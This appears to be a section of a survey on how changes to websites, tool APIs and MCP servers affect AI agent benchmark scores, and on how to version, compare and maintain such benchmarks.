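The agents in this study controlled the programs through code and never saw the screen, so the results are more relevant to changes in tools and APIs than to moved buttons. They do show that making software more convenient for people can also help agents, so a score from an old release can be too low for the current one.

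### Temporary faults and lasting redesigns

Some disturbances disappear if the agent tries again. *WAREX*, by Su Kara, Fazle Faisal and Suman Nath, places a proxy between the agent and the site. The proxy can delay pages, return error messages or insert pop-ups without changing the site itself. With GPT-4o, an older model, simulated network errors cut the success rate on WebVoyager from 42% to 2%. Telling the agent to refresh the page after a temporary error brought the rate back to 41%.

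The same instruction helped less on other benchmarks. On WebArena, network errors lowered the score from 12.4% to 3.7%, and the instruction raised it only to 7.1%. On REAL it didn't help at all. Each benchmark used a different harness, and an agent also has to recognise the error and have enough steps left to recover.

Retrying works when a fault is temporary, because it may be gone the next time. In *StressWeb*, each action had a 35% chance of failing, so an agent that notices a failure and tries again will fail twice in a row about 12% of the time and three times in a row about 4% of the time. After a redesign, refreshing the page brings back the same new design, so an agent that cannot find the search icon has to look for another route instead of retrying.

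A temporary interruption can affect the rest of an agent's task. Kara, Faisal and Nath inserted a pop-up offering free bitcoin, and GPT-4o clicked its "accept" button, which led to another website, in 109 of 112 tasks. Some agents realised they were on the wrong site and tried to leave, but others continued their task there, including one that searched for a laptop on a prank site.

Temporary faults and redesigns also affect repeated tests differently. Temporary faults add noise, which averages out over runs on different days. A score that counts the best of three attempts can hide them almost completely. A redesign changes the agent's underlying success rate, so more runs only measure the new rate more precisely. If an agent starts failing on a live site, the tester can repeat the failed tasks a few days later and ask a person to try them on the same day. If the person succeeds and the agent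 keeps failing, the agent probably can't handle the new design, unless the site is blocking it.

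## Do agents still succeed after their tools and APIs change?

A website redesign doesn't affect agents that work through an API, because they don't use the site's pages. But the provider can change which requests the API accepts or what the returned data mean, and an agent that passed its tests before the change may then fail.

### Five changes to one tool

Before an agent can use a tool, its harness gives the model a definition of it. A simplified definition for a train-ticket tool might look like this:

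```
name:         get-tickets
description:  Lists trains between two places on a given day.
parameters:   fromStation  (required)  station name or code
              toStation    (required)  station name or code
              date         (required)  day of travel
```

The model reads the definition and writes a call, such as `get-tickets(fromStation="Beijing", toStation="Shanghai", date="2026-12-09")`. The table shows how five kinds of change would affect that call.

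| Change | Example | What happens to the old call |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `fromStation` becomes `origin` | The server rejects it |
| New required parameter | Every call must include `seatClass` | The server rejects it |
| Reworded description | A note mentions a tool for looking up station codes | It still works |
| Removal | The provider withdraws `get-tickets` | The server rejects it |
| Changed behaviour under the same name | `date` now means the day of arrival | It works but may return the wrong trains |

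After a renaming, an ordinary program with the old call written into its code would stop working, but an agent that receives the new definition at the start of each run can write the new call. A new required parameter, such as seat class, is harder to handle if the user never mentioned it, because the agent has to ask or guess. After a tool is removed, the agent can succeed only if other tools do the same job.

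Rewording a tool's description doesn't affect an ordinary program, but it can affect an agent, because agents choose tools by reading their descriptions. If a tool's behaviour changes but its definition stays the same, neither the program nor the agent gets any warning.

### How often tools change

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly real tools change. They studied MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Every week for three months, they tried to reach the servers of 1,869 projects on the hosting platform Smithery. The share of servers available fell from 72.7% in week 1 to 52.0% in week 12.

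That is a fall of 20.7 percentage points. The paper's introduction describes it as 20.7% of servers being unavailable, but by week 12 the unavailable share was 48%. Weeks 1 and 12 are eleven weeks apart, so the half-life formula used earlier for website tasks gives

$$r = \frac{-\ln(52.0/72.7)}{11} \approx 0.030 \text{ per week}, \qquad h \approx 23 \text{ weeks}.$$

This is less than a quarter of the two-year half-life of Mind2Web's recorded tasks. It probably exaggerates the risk for a company that pays for a well-maintained API, because more than a quarter of the servers were already unavailable in week 1, which suggests that the platform hosts many neglected projects. The most common errors were "bad request" and "internal server error". Liu and colleagues attribute both to compatibility conflicts after updates, but a server that rejects one tester's request might still accept a request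 with different settings.

They also traced the published code of 515 servers through 9,273 versions. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and deprecated (withdrawn or marked for withdrawal) another 22.1%, so 54.6% had changed in some way. These figures cover each server's whole release history, and those histories vary in length, so they don't give a yearly rate. They also overstate how often old calls break, because rewording a tool's description counts as a modification. Rewording descriptions and adding new tools were the two most common kinds of change in the published code.

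### What happened when researchers changed 123 servers

Old versions of real servers often no longer run, so Liu and colleagues simulated the changes. They defined 11 kinds of change, based on those they had observed. Claude Opus 4.5 then edited the source code of 123 servers, making one kind of change per round. The edits were supposed to preserve what the tools did and keep them compatible with older calls. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks on the original servers, again after three rounds of changes, and again after five. Another model, DeepSeek-Chat, graded how fully each attempt met the request on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows results for six of the twelve models.

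| Model | Original servers | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

The drops of 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are relative to each model's original score. Each lost about one point on the ten-point scale, which doesn't mean that 14 more tasks in every hundred failed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same as these two on the original servers but lost a little over a third as much, so the three agents were no longer equal after the updates. Llama-3.3-70B may have held steady because its score was already low.

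Among three of the strongest models, adding a tool lowered the score most, by 0.96 points on average. Updating a tool's description lowered it by 0.81 and removing a tool by only 0.13, while pruning parameters raised it slightly. Liu and colleagues explain that the removals mostly got rid of redundant tools, which left the agent with a simpler choice. Claude Opus 4.5 picked which change to make to each server, so some of these differences may come from the servers rather than the changes.

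One task was to find morning high-speed trains from Beijing to Shanghai and add them to a travel plan. On the original server, the agent called `get-tickets` directly, received all the trains between the two cities and earned a perfect score. The updated server had a new optional price filter and a longer description, including a note that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes first, then searched for trains between only one pair of stations, so its list was incomplete and its score fell to 5. If the update was compatible with older calls, as intended, the original call would still have worked.

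The agents' errors fit this example. Planning and reasoning errors each rose by about 35%, while malformed calls and poor tool choices did not increase significantly. The agents could still operate the tools but used them in worse sequences.

A smaller test used 50 historical versions of real servers and 86 tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the historical ones, and both Claude models also did worse on the historical versions. The agents therefore did better after real updates, as they did with newer desktop software in *A Decade in a Day*. If the tasks were written for the current tools, the older servers may also have lacked something the tasks needed. Liu and colleagues take the results as confirmation that the problem exists outside their simulation, but the results show only that scores depend on the server's version, not that real updates usually lower them.

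### Checking and repairing calls

Software can catch some of these failures before they reach the user. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested this with three kinds of change that didn't affect what the tools do: outdated examples in descriptions, renamed parameters, and distractors, which are extra tools with similar descriptions. They tested their main model, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, on 300 examples from DICE-BENCH, where it has to work out a tool call from a conversation, and 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calls.

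In the DICE-BENCH experiment that also tested each change separately, all three together lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 71.3%. Outdated examples alone lowered it by 1.3 points, and renamed parameters alone by 0.7, or about two tasks in 300. Adding a single distractor tool lowered it by 4.7 points, almost as much as all three changes combined. However, each task had originally offered only one tool, so the distractor made the model choose between tools, which the original task had not required. One more tool might matter less to an agent that already has 25.

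On BFCL, the researchers applied stronger changes, including three distractors. The model then failed 45 examples it had previously got right, compared with 22 on DICE-BENCH.

Their repair layer, SchemaShield-Lite, needs no retraining. It works in three steps:

1. A validator compares the model's call with the current definition and lists any errors, such as a missing parameter.
2. If the call doesn't name a tool, the model chooses again from the available ones.
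3. The model receives the list of errors and has one chance to correct the call.

A second attempt with the error list recovered 19 of the 22 failures on DICE-BENCH and 33 of the 45 on BFCL, without breaking any answers that were still right. Overall accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.3% on DICE-BENCH and from 58.0% to 80.5% on BFCL. Part of the gain came from fixing mistakes the model had made before the changes. A second attempt without the error list helped by only one or two points, so the list accounted for most of the improvement. The repairs used 33–47% more tokens (the units of text that providers charge for).

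The layer helped other models less. Llama-4-Scout often failed to name a tool even when asked again, and the layer recovered only one of its 11 failures on BFCL. GPT-4o-mini had little to recover, as the changes had lowered its accuracy only from 86.5% to 84.0%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compared their changes with 11 items from the changelogs of Notion and Stripe, two companies with public APIs. Six items matched the study's changes to descriptions or parameters, three resembled its added tools, and two were larger reorganisations it did not cover.

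The validator can detect only calls that break the definition's rules. In the train-ticket example, every call was valid, so the repair layer would have had nothing to correct.

### Agents that remember the old tools

An agent may receive a tool's new definition and still act on the old one, because it learned the old one in training. Kim, Choi and colleagues (*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, 2026) trained small models on a text-based game of household tasks and then changed the tools. To move to a drawer, the agent originally called `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`. In a mild change, this became `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`. In a stronger one, the researchers merged 13 tools into five, and the call became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`.

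Agents trained with only brief tool descriptions coped with the new names but not with the merged tools. One such agent succeeded on 2.7% of tasks after the merger, compared with 13.5% for the same model without this training. Another made invalid calls 81% of the time, often to tools that did not exist, such as `GoToLocation`. An agent trained with fuller descriptions and a list of valid tools at every step did much better, though its success rate still fell from 86.9% to 69.6%. As with the website designs in *TimeWarp*, an agent trained on one fixed version can do worse on another version than an untrained agent.

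*Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* (2024) found that models trained only on unchanging tools were less robust to changes. It introduced ToolQA-D, the first benchmark made specifically to test this, which used GPT-4 to alter the names, parameters and response formats of APIs. The paper's training method, ToolEVO, lets a model try different sequences of calls on changing tools and learn from the results.

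ToolQA-D altered the interfaces of existing tools, while *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulated how a whole service develops. Its system, ProEvolve, started from one online shop with 51 tools and generated 50 histories of it. In each history, the shop first gained new features, then gained shortcuts that replaced several calls with one, and finally lost some tools. This produced 200 versions of the shop and 3,000 tasks. The table gives the average share of each task's stages that the agents completed.

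| Model | Original | New features | Shortcuts | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

Four of the five models did worse in the shop after tools were removed. GPT-5 made 20.6 calls per task, up from 8.1, partly because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. The removals in *MCPEvol-Bench* did little harm because the agent didn't need most of the removed tools.

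Li and colleagues generated a separate set of tasks for each version, so some of the differences between versions may be due to task difficulty. Adding tools helped more often in their study than in *MCPEvol-Bench*, perhaps because agents could use the new tools in the new tasks. The tasks in *MCPEvol-Bench* stayed the same, so an added tool was mostly one more option for the agent to consider.

Agents can also keep old definitions in memory. When Li and colleagues gave agents records of their work on earlier versions of the shop, most made fewer calls but completed no more of their tasks, and some completed less.

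The same API update could be harmless for one user and damaging for another. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a statistics API starts to require the parameter `method="pearson"`. For a light user, the agent may fail once and then correct itself. Another user's agent may have stored the old form of the call and built a report-writing routine on it, so several kinds of report could go wrong. Ordinary testing could miss this problem, because an agent with an empty memory may pass a test after an API change while the same agent fails for its most regular users.

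### Loud and silent failures

In the train-ticket example, every call succeeded, so nothing would have appeared in an error log. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, distinguishes failures where the tool returns an explicit error from those where it returns a plausible wrong value. Renaming a parameter normally causes an explicit error because the server rejects the old call, but a change of behaviour under the same name causes a silent failure.

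Kraishan gave six models 24 tasks in simulated services, including a travel-booking system and a trading platform, and inserted at most one fault into each run. With the silent fault, a tool could return a number that was wrong by 20–60% or a list with an item missing. An AI judge read what the agent wrote next and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
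|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Overall, agents treated explicit errors as a problem 91.3% of the time. The 58.8% for wrong values flatters them, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked properly. Suppose they really notice a share $q$ of the faults and raise false alarms at the usual rate $b$ on the rest. The observed rate is then $d = q + (1-q)b$, which gives

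$$q = \frac{d-b}{1-b}.$$

By this estimate, agents noticed about 88% of explicit errors but only 44% of wrong values. Telling two of the models to check every result made no difference. Models that reason at length before answering noticed fewer faults than ordinary models from the same families, by 9.3 points on average.

The baseline for the last column is 63.3%, because two fault-free runs of the same task often end differently. Only the missing tool clearly lowered the agents' chance of recovering, so an obvious failure can do more than a hidden one to stop a task from being finished. Wrong values had little apparent effect on this measure, which covers only the data stored in the service. If an agent reads the wrong account balance and reports it to the user, the stored data are still correct, so a checker that looks only at the database would pass the run.

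These faults were temporary, like the network errors in *WAREX*, so agents may find real changes harder to handle. When a tool's behaviour really changes, every call gives the new result, so a second call doesn't expose the problem.

Software tests can miss silent changes for a similar reason. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. One change made Python's `sum()` function more accurate. Adding ten copies of 0.1 used to give 0.9999999999999999 and now gives 1.0, so a program that compares new totals with stored ones may find mismatches even though nothing has crashed.

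For each change, the researchers listed possible repairs to an old program and measured how many of the wrong ones would pass a pre-release check. A check using typical inputs passed 41% of the wrong repairs overall, 57% where the change was silent and 30% where it caused an explicit error. Adding one input, designed from the release notes to exercise the change, reduced the share to 6.5% overall and 8% for silent changes.

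These percentages depend on which wrong repairs are on the list. Chen and colleagues added wrong repairs that matched the old program on typical inputs, and about 17% of these still passed with the extra input. They also had models write whole programs instead of choosing from a list. The extra input cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71% to 48% for GPT-5.6 Luna, which wrote just 23 wrong programs.

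The study did not include web APIs, but the same weakness could affect an agent evaluation. If all the tasks are typical requests, an agent may pass them after an API changes but give wrong answers in the cases the change affects.

This makes silent failures more serious for a company with an agent in use. A loud failure raises the error rate on the company's dashboard and gives a repair layer something to correct, and the agent usually detects it. A silent failure can escape all three checks and reach the user as a confident answer, while the company still trusts its old test result. Kraishan therefore recommends checking the values that tools return as well as counting their errors.

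The company also needs to know what the right values are. Chen and colleagues got theirs by running the old program on the old version of the software. A web API customer usually can't do that once the provider has replaced the old version, so they have to save some requests and replies in advance. Even then, a different reply may only mean that the trains or prices have changed.

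## How can results from different benchmark versions be compared?

When websites and tools change, maintainers repair their benchmarks, so agents tested before and after a repair have taken different tests. Readers can compare the scores only if they know which version of the benchmark each score comes from. This was often unclear after OSWorld was upgraded in place.

### What a version label should contain

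| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Task set | Version number, and any tasks the tester removed or reworded |
| Environment | Digest of each image, and whether the network was on |
| Checker | Version of the program, or the judge model and its instructions |
| Agent software | Model, harness and effort setting |
| Limits | Steps, time, memory and processors |
| Location | Country and network from which the agent connected |
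| Run dates | First and last day of the runs, and of the judging |

A benchmark version consists of the task set, environment and checker. Two runs on the same version can still differ in everything else. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in the Codex harness and 78.2% in Terminus 2. The date of a run also matters, even when the version number fixes every file, because Terminal-Bench lets agents use the open internet.

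It also helps to record the version of the code that turns raw results into a published figure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the statistical model used for these estimates. Correcting it lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and for earlier models by less, although the agents' runs had not changed.

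### Terminal-Bench's numbering rule

Since version 4.0, released in August 2026, Terminal-Bench has used version numbers that tell testers what to do with old results. The numbers have three parts, as in 4.0.0:

- If the first number rises, testers must rerun the agents. This covers changes to anything the agent meets, such as its instructions, data, tools, time or memory.
- If the second number rises, they regrade saved runs, because only the checker has changed.
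- If the third number rises, they can reuse old results. This covers changes that shouldn't affect scores, such as corrections to the documentation.

The checker for one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task required a database file to stay unchanged, although the instructions didn't say so. The table classifies three changes a maintainer could make to the task.

| Change | Number that rises | Old results |
|---|---|---|
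| Correct a spelling mistake in notes that the agent never sees | Third | Reuse |
| Make the checker accept any file that holds the right records | Second | Regrade |
| Tell the agent to leave the file unchanged | First | Rerun |

The last two changes repair the same defect, but rewording the instructions costs much more because every agent has to attempt the task again.

The rule applies to each task separately. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* explains that the benchmark's version number follows the largest change to any of its tasks, while testers rerun or regrade only the tasks that need it. A jump from 4.0.0 to 5.0.0 could mean that one task changed or that all did.

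Regrading works only if testers saved what the checker needs. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has run the agent and the checker in separate containers. When the agent finishes, the system saves the agent's output files and passes them to the checker, so a new checker can examine the same files months later. If the new checker needs something that nobody saved, such as a program that was running, the tester has to rerun the agent.

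Pinning a changing dependency is harder to classify. Terminal-Bench lists it among the changes that allow earlier results to be reused, which makes sense if the pin preserves the environment that earlier agents had. But suppose a task installs the newest version of a package. Agent A attempts the task in March and gets version 5. The package's owner releases version 6 in May, and agent B gets that version in June. If the benchmark's maintainers then pin version 5, A's result still applies but B's may not. It is safest to reuse only the runs that had the pinned version, which may be identifiable from the logs or run dates, and to rerun the others.

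Terminal-Bench avoided this problem in version 4.0, which pinned images but also made so many other changes that every agent had to be rerun. The maintainers removed eight of the 74 tasks, fixed 19 others and gave every task a time limit of eight hours. Even runs that had finished within the old limits couldn't be kept, because Terminal-Bench tells agents how long they have, and an agent with more time might have worked differently.

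### A bridge run

When two agents have been tested only on different versions, a tester can rerun the older agent on the new version. This is called a bridge run. Suppose agent A scored 60% on version 1 and agent B scored 72% on version 2. B seems to be 12 points better. The tester then runs A on version 2, and it scores 68%. The 12 points divide into

$$72 - 60 = \underbrace{(72 - 68)}_{\text{B against A}} + \underbrace{(68 - 60)}_{\text{version 2 against version 1}} = 4 + 8.$$

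The agents differ by only four points on the same test. The other eight points come from the change of version and any random variation between A's two runs.

The four points may be luck too. Suppose version 2 has 100 tasks and each agent attempted each task once. Both agents passed 60 tasks, B alone passed 12, A alone passed eight, and both failed 20. Only the 20 tasks on which they differed tell us which agent is better. With $b = 12$, $c = 8$ and $n = 100$, the standard error of the gap is

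$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{19.84}}{100} \approx 4.5 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% interval runs from about −5 to +13 points, so A could easily be the better agent. If the agents kept differing on a fifth of the tasks, the interval around a four-point gap would exclude zero only with about 480 tasks. Repeating the same 100 tasks would reduce the effect of random variation between runs, but it wouldn't show whether B would still lead on a different set of similar tasks.

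It would also be a mistake to use the eight points to estimate that B would have scored 64% on version 1, because a change of version can affect agents very differently. Scores from three versions of Terminal-Bench show this.

| Model | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | Change, 3.0 to 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% | +10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 34.4% | 37.3% | +2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% | +2.5 |
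| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% | +3.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% | −2.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% | 12.4% | −5.4 |

A tester who compared the versions using only Fable 5 would conclude that 4.0 was much easier than 3.0, while one who used only Sonnet 5 would conclude that it was slightly harder. The 4.0 scores have margins of error of about three or four points, so most of these changes could be due to chance, though Fable 5's gain probably isn't. Grok 4.5 ran in a different harness on each version, so its lower score on 4.0 can't be attributed to the tasks alone.

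The removal of easy tasks may explain part of Sonnet 5's fall. Two of the eight removed tasks were so easy that the latest models solved them on every attempt. If Sonnet 5 had passed both, removing them would lower its score from 14.6% to about 12.2% with no change in its abilities. It would lower Fable 5's score by less than two points, because removing a task that every model passes lowers a low score more than a high one.

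To compare scores across two versions of a benchmark, it is better to rerun several agents of different strengths on the new version than to rerun only the previous leader. The top score on a leaderboard usually includes some good luck that won't recur in the rerun.

### When the earlier agent is no longer available

A bridge run, which tests the old agent on the new version, may become impossible because companies withdraw old models. Without A's 68% from that run, nobody could tell how much of the 12-point gap came from differences between the agents. If version 1 still runs, the tester can run B on it instead. If only the checker has changed, regrading A's saved files is enough.

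A third agent, C, can also link the versions if it has run on both. Adding C's lead over A on version 1 to B's lead over C on version 2 gives an estimate of B's lead over A. But this estimate combines the errors of four scores, and its standard error could reach about nine points with 100 tasks. The method also assumes that the version change affected A and C equally, which the Terminal-Bench scores give little reason to expect.

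METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how one benchmark dealt with missing agents. METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new software for running the tests. It re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others had been withdrawn, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and some were too weak to affect the trend. METR ran two models on the new tasks before their developers withdrew them, but it had to use the old software.

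The new estimates ranged from 57% lower than the old ones, for one version of GPT-4, to 55% higher, for GPT-5. To find out how much the software mattered, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. The estimate for o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 in the new system, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Three models that attempted the new tasks in both systems got nearly the same results. METR concluded that the new tasks and chance explained most of the changes.

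METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and combined them with the new ones in a single trend. The time horizon in this trend doubles every 196 days, the same as before the update. This agreement is weak evidence that the old and new estimates can be validly combined. The estimates for both versions of GPT-4 fell on the new tasks, and those for the three older models might have fallen too. If so, the combined trend understates the rate of progress. Among models released since 2023, for which METR had both kinds of estimate, the doubling time was 165 days with the old estimates and 131 days with the new ones.

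### Comparing agents on the unchanged tasks

If some tasks are identical in both versions, the tester can compare the agents on those tasks without running anything again. Suppose 70 of the 100 tasks in the earlier example are unchanged, and that A passed 49 of them and B passed 51. B then leads by about three percentage points on these tasks. This is close to its four-point lead in the bridge run and far below the 12-point lead in the published scores. The standard error will be larger than before because there are fewer tasks.

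The unchanged tasks are rarely a fair sample, though. Maintainers repair tasks that agents fail and remove those that every agent passes, so both kinds are missing from the comparison. On a live benchmark, the surviving tasks will tend to be on sites that seldom change, so an agent that handles redesigns well gains no advantage. Old tasks have also had more time to leak. Two of the eight tasks removed from Terminal-Bench 4.0 had public solutions.

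New tasks often test something that the old ones hardly covered. In METR's update, the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The tasks in both versions are therefore mostly shorter, so a comparison based on them could miss much of the progress on long tasks.

### What a stable ranking shows

Agents often rank in roughly the same order from one version of a benchmark to the next, as they did when Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 tasks. A stable ranking is good evidence that the versions measure similar abilities, but it is little help in predicting how often an agent will succeed.

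Terminal-Bench 3.0, for example, had new tasks that were harder than those in 2.1. Of the six models with scores on both versions, Fable 5 came first each time, and only Grok 4.5 moved more than one place. But all six scored at least 50 points lower on 3.0. A company that wanted an agent with a success rate of at least 75% would have found five models that qualified on 2.1 and none on 3.0. The company couldn't tell from either version's scores how often an agent would succeed at its own work, which may be easier than one set of tasks and harder than the other.

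The gaps between agents' scores can also change while their order stays the same. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 on version 3.0. A buyer deciding whether the better model is worth a higher price needs to know the size of the gap.

### Running agents in the same time window

When the websites in a live benchmark change, testers can no longer run a new agent on last year's version. To compare it with an older agent, they have to rerun the older agent at the same time, so that changes to the websites affect both scores about equally.

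*RMSWeb* compares six models in this way: an untrained model, one trained on recorded runs, and one given further reinforcement learning, each in a small and a large size. Each model attempted every task three times. On WebVoyager, the small model's score rose from 51.1% to 82.7% after training on recorded runs, and to 86.4% after reinforcement learning. Because all of these runs took place in the same time window, changes in the websites are unlikely to explain the improvement.

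The paper also lists a GPT-5 agent at 90.6%, but this figure comes from another team, which tested at a different time and used 595 tasks instead of 588. The 4.2-point gap between this agent and the small trained model is therefore much less informative than the 3.7 points gained in the last stage of training. On WebTailBench, the judges differed as well, because the *RMSWeb* team replaced the benchmark's own judge with one that could also read the page's code. The team had reviewed runs that the original judge had marked as failures and found that some were marked wrongly, but it did not describe a similar review of the successes. The change could therefore have made the scores too high.

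Even within one window, it is better to run the agents in turn on each task than to finish one agent before starting the next. That way, if a site goes down for an afternoon, the outage affects all the agents. However, sites are more likely to block them if they all run from one IP address.

### What Evaluation Cards ask authors to report

Readers can make these comparisons only if authors publish the details. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, propose a standard record to accompany evaluation results. They based it on a review of 52 papers and interviews with people who run or use evaluations. On versions and later use, it asks authors to report:

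- how they number versions and record changes, so that readers can judge whether scores are comparable
- their plans for updating the evaluation and eventually retiring it
- when it remains valid for new models or systems, and when it needs redesigning or recalibrating
- which events should lead them to reconsider it, such as leaked answers, scores near the maximum or a change to the system under test
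- who maintains it and how users can report faults

The record should also include the settings the tester actually used and any differences between the tested system and the deployed one. The literature review did not cover agent testing, but Reuel and colleagues expect most of the recommendations to apply to it.

Few published results come close to this standard. Reuel and colleagues built a website that uses public sources to fill in part of the record automatically for about 100,000 results. Every agent result lacked the fields for the run's plan and limits. No benchmark had an entry stating whether it was still maintained, had been withdrawn or had a newer version. Authors have to supply that entry themselves, so it may be missing partly because the system is new.

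The website also flags scores for the same model and benchmark that differ by more than 5% between organisations. It flagged 94 of the 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported a comparable result. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for sampling error. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, two runs of the same agent will often differ by more than five points.

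## What does it take to keep a test suite current?

Maintainers can keep a benchmark up to date in four ways: having a program fill in the dates at the start of a test, repairing broken tasks, replacing tasks that are beyond repair, or issuing new tasks on a schedule. Some of these methods do nothing about memorised answers, which a model has seen in its training data and can repeat without doing the task.

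| Method | What it fixes | What it leaves | Earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in dates | Lapsed dates | All other drift, and memorised answers | Usually still comparable |
| Repairing a task | Drift in that task | Most memorised answers | Regrade or rerun |
| Replacing a task | Drift and memorised answers in that task | The rest of the suite | Rerun |
| Issuing new tasks | Memorised answers, until the new ones leak | Drift in any old tasks that remain | Comparable only on shared tasks |

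### Filling in dates

Akkil and colleagues' date template for the Bali hotel task is two short pieces of code that the test program evaluates on the day of the run.

| | Arrival | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | Jan 1 2024 | Jan 4 2024 |
| Template | `now() + timedelta(days=20)` | `now() + timedelta(days=24)` |
| Filled in on 30 April 2025 | May 20 2025 | May 24 2025 |

A template that sets dates relative to the day of the test takes almost no work to run, and its dates never expire. The difficulty can still vary a little. A test run on 5 June requires a room from 25 June, in the same month, while one run on 15 June requires a room from 5 July, which may take an extra click in the calendar. The stay may also fall in a holiday week, when few rooms are free.

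Moving a task's dates forward by a fixed number of days doesn't always work. One WebVoyager task asks for a Paris hotel for "the weekend of March 3-5, 2024", but those dates ran from Sunday to Tuesday. In 2023 they ran from Friday to Sunday, so changing only the year can easily cause this kind of error. A template for this task has to look up the next suitable weekend.

Akkil and colleagues set a fixed time for tasks that depend on the time of day. For example, they changed a search for locksmiths that are "open now" to one for locksmiths open at 10 a.m., so the right answer no longer depends on the hour or the tester's time zone.

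### PersonaTrail's upkeep, step by step

Templates can't help when a shop redesigns its pages or stops selling a product. *PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for these cases. The benchmark has 2,524 requests on 317 live websites, and each request leaves out something that the agent must find in the user's browsing history, such as the user's favourite genre when the request is for a book. An AI agent created the histories by visiting the real sites, usually five to eight times for each kind of request. The recordings of those visits also help with upkeep.

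Before each round of evaluation, the maintainers take every task through up to four steps:

1. **Replay.** A program repeats the recorded clicks and entries on the live site. If at least three recordings reach the pages where they originally ended, the task stays. This step is cheap because it doesn't use an AI model.
2. **Try.** If fewer than three replays succeed, a capable model attempts the task. It receives the complete request, including the target, such as the title of the book. If it succeeds, the task stays.
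3. **Revive.** If the model fails as well, the maintainers look for a new target that fits the same preference, such as another mystery novel that the site still offers. They leave the rest of the task alone.
4. **Drop.** If they can't repair the task this way, they exclude it.

They then publish a dated version of the benchmark with a list of the excluded tasks.

The replay step may leave some impossible tasks in the test suite. Some requests ask the agent to return to one particular page, such as the page for the book the user looked at on 25 May. Suppose there are six recordings for this kind of request and three of the pages have disappeared. The other three replays succeed, so the task stays, even if the requested page is one of the missing ones. Maintainers could prevent this by requiring the replay for the requested page to succeed.

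### When a model decides which tasks are possible

A model may fail a task because the task has become impossible or because it is too hard for that model. PersonaTrail's second step can't distinguish these cases, so it can remove or alter tasks that a better agent could have completed.

Using a model to check which tasks are still possible can favour that model. For example, models A and B might each complete 70 of 100 tasks on redesigned websites, with only 55 in common, when all 100 are still possible. If the benchmark keeps only the tasks that A completed, A scores 100% and B scores 79% (55 out of 70), although they did equally well on the full list.

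Yang and colleagues suggest Qwen3.6-27B as one of the models for checking. It also generated the benchmark's tasks and recordings, and it is one of the six models they tested. The bias is probably much smaller than in the example, because the checking model is given the target and doesn't have to work out the user's preference, which is a large part of what makes the tasks difficult for the agents being tested.

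The bias also affects tasks on changed sites more than others. Tasks on unchanged sites mostly pass the replay, so the model never attempts them. It mainly attempts tasks on sites that have changed, and it will fail some of these because of a redesign. If maintainers remove the tasks it fails, the benchmark will overstate how well agents cope with redesigns.

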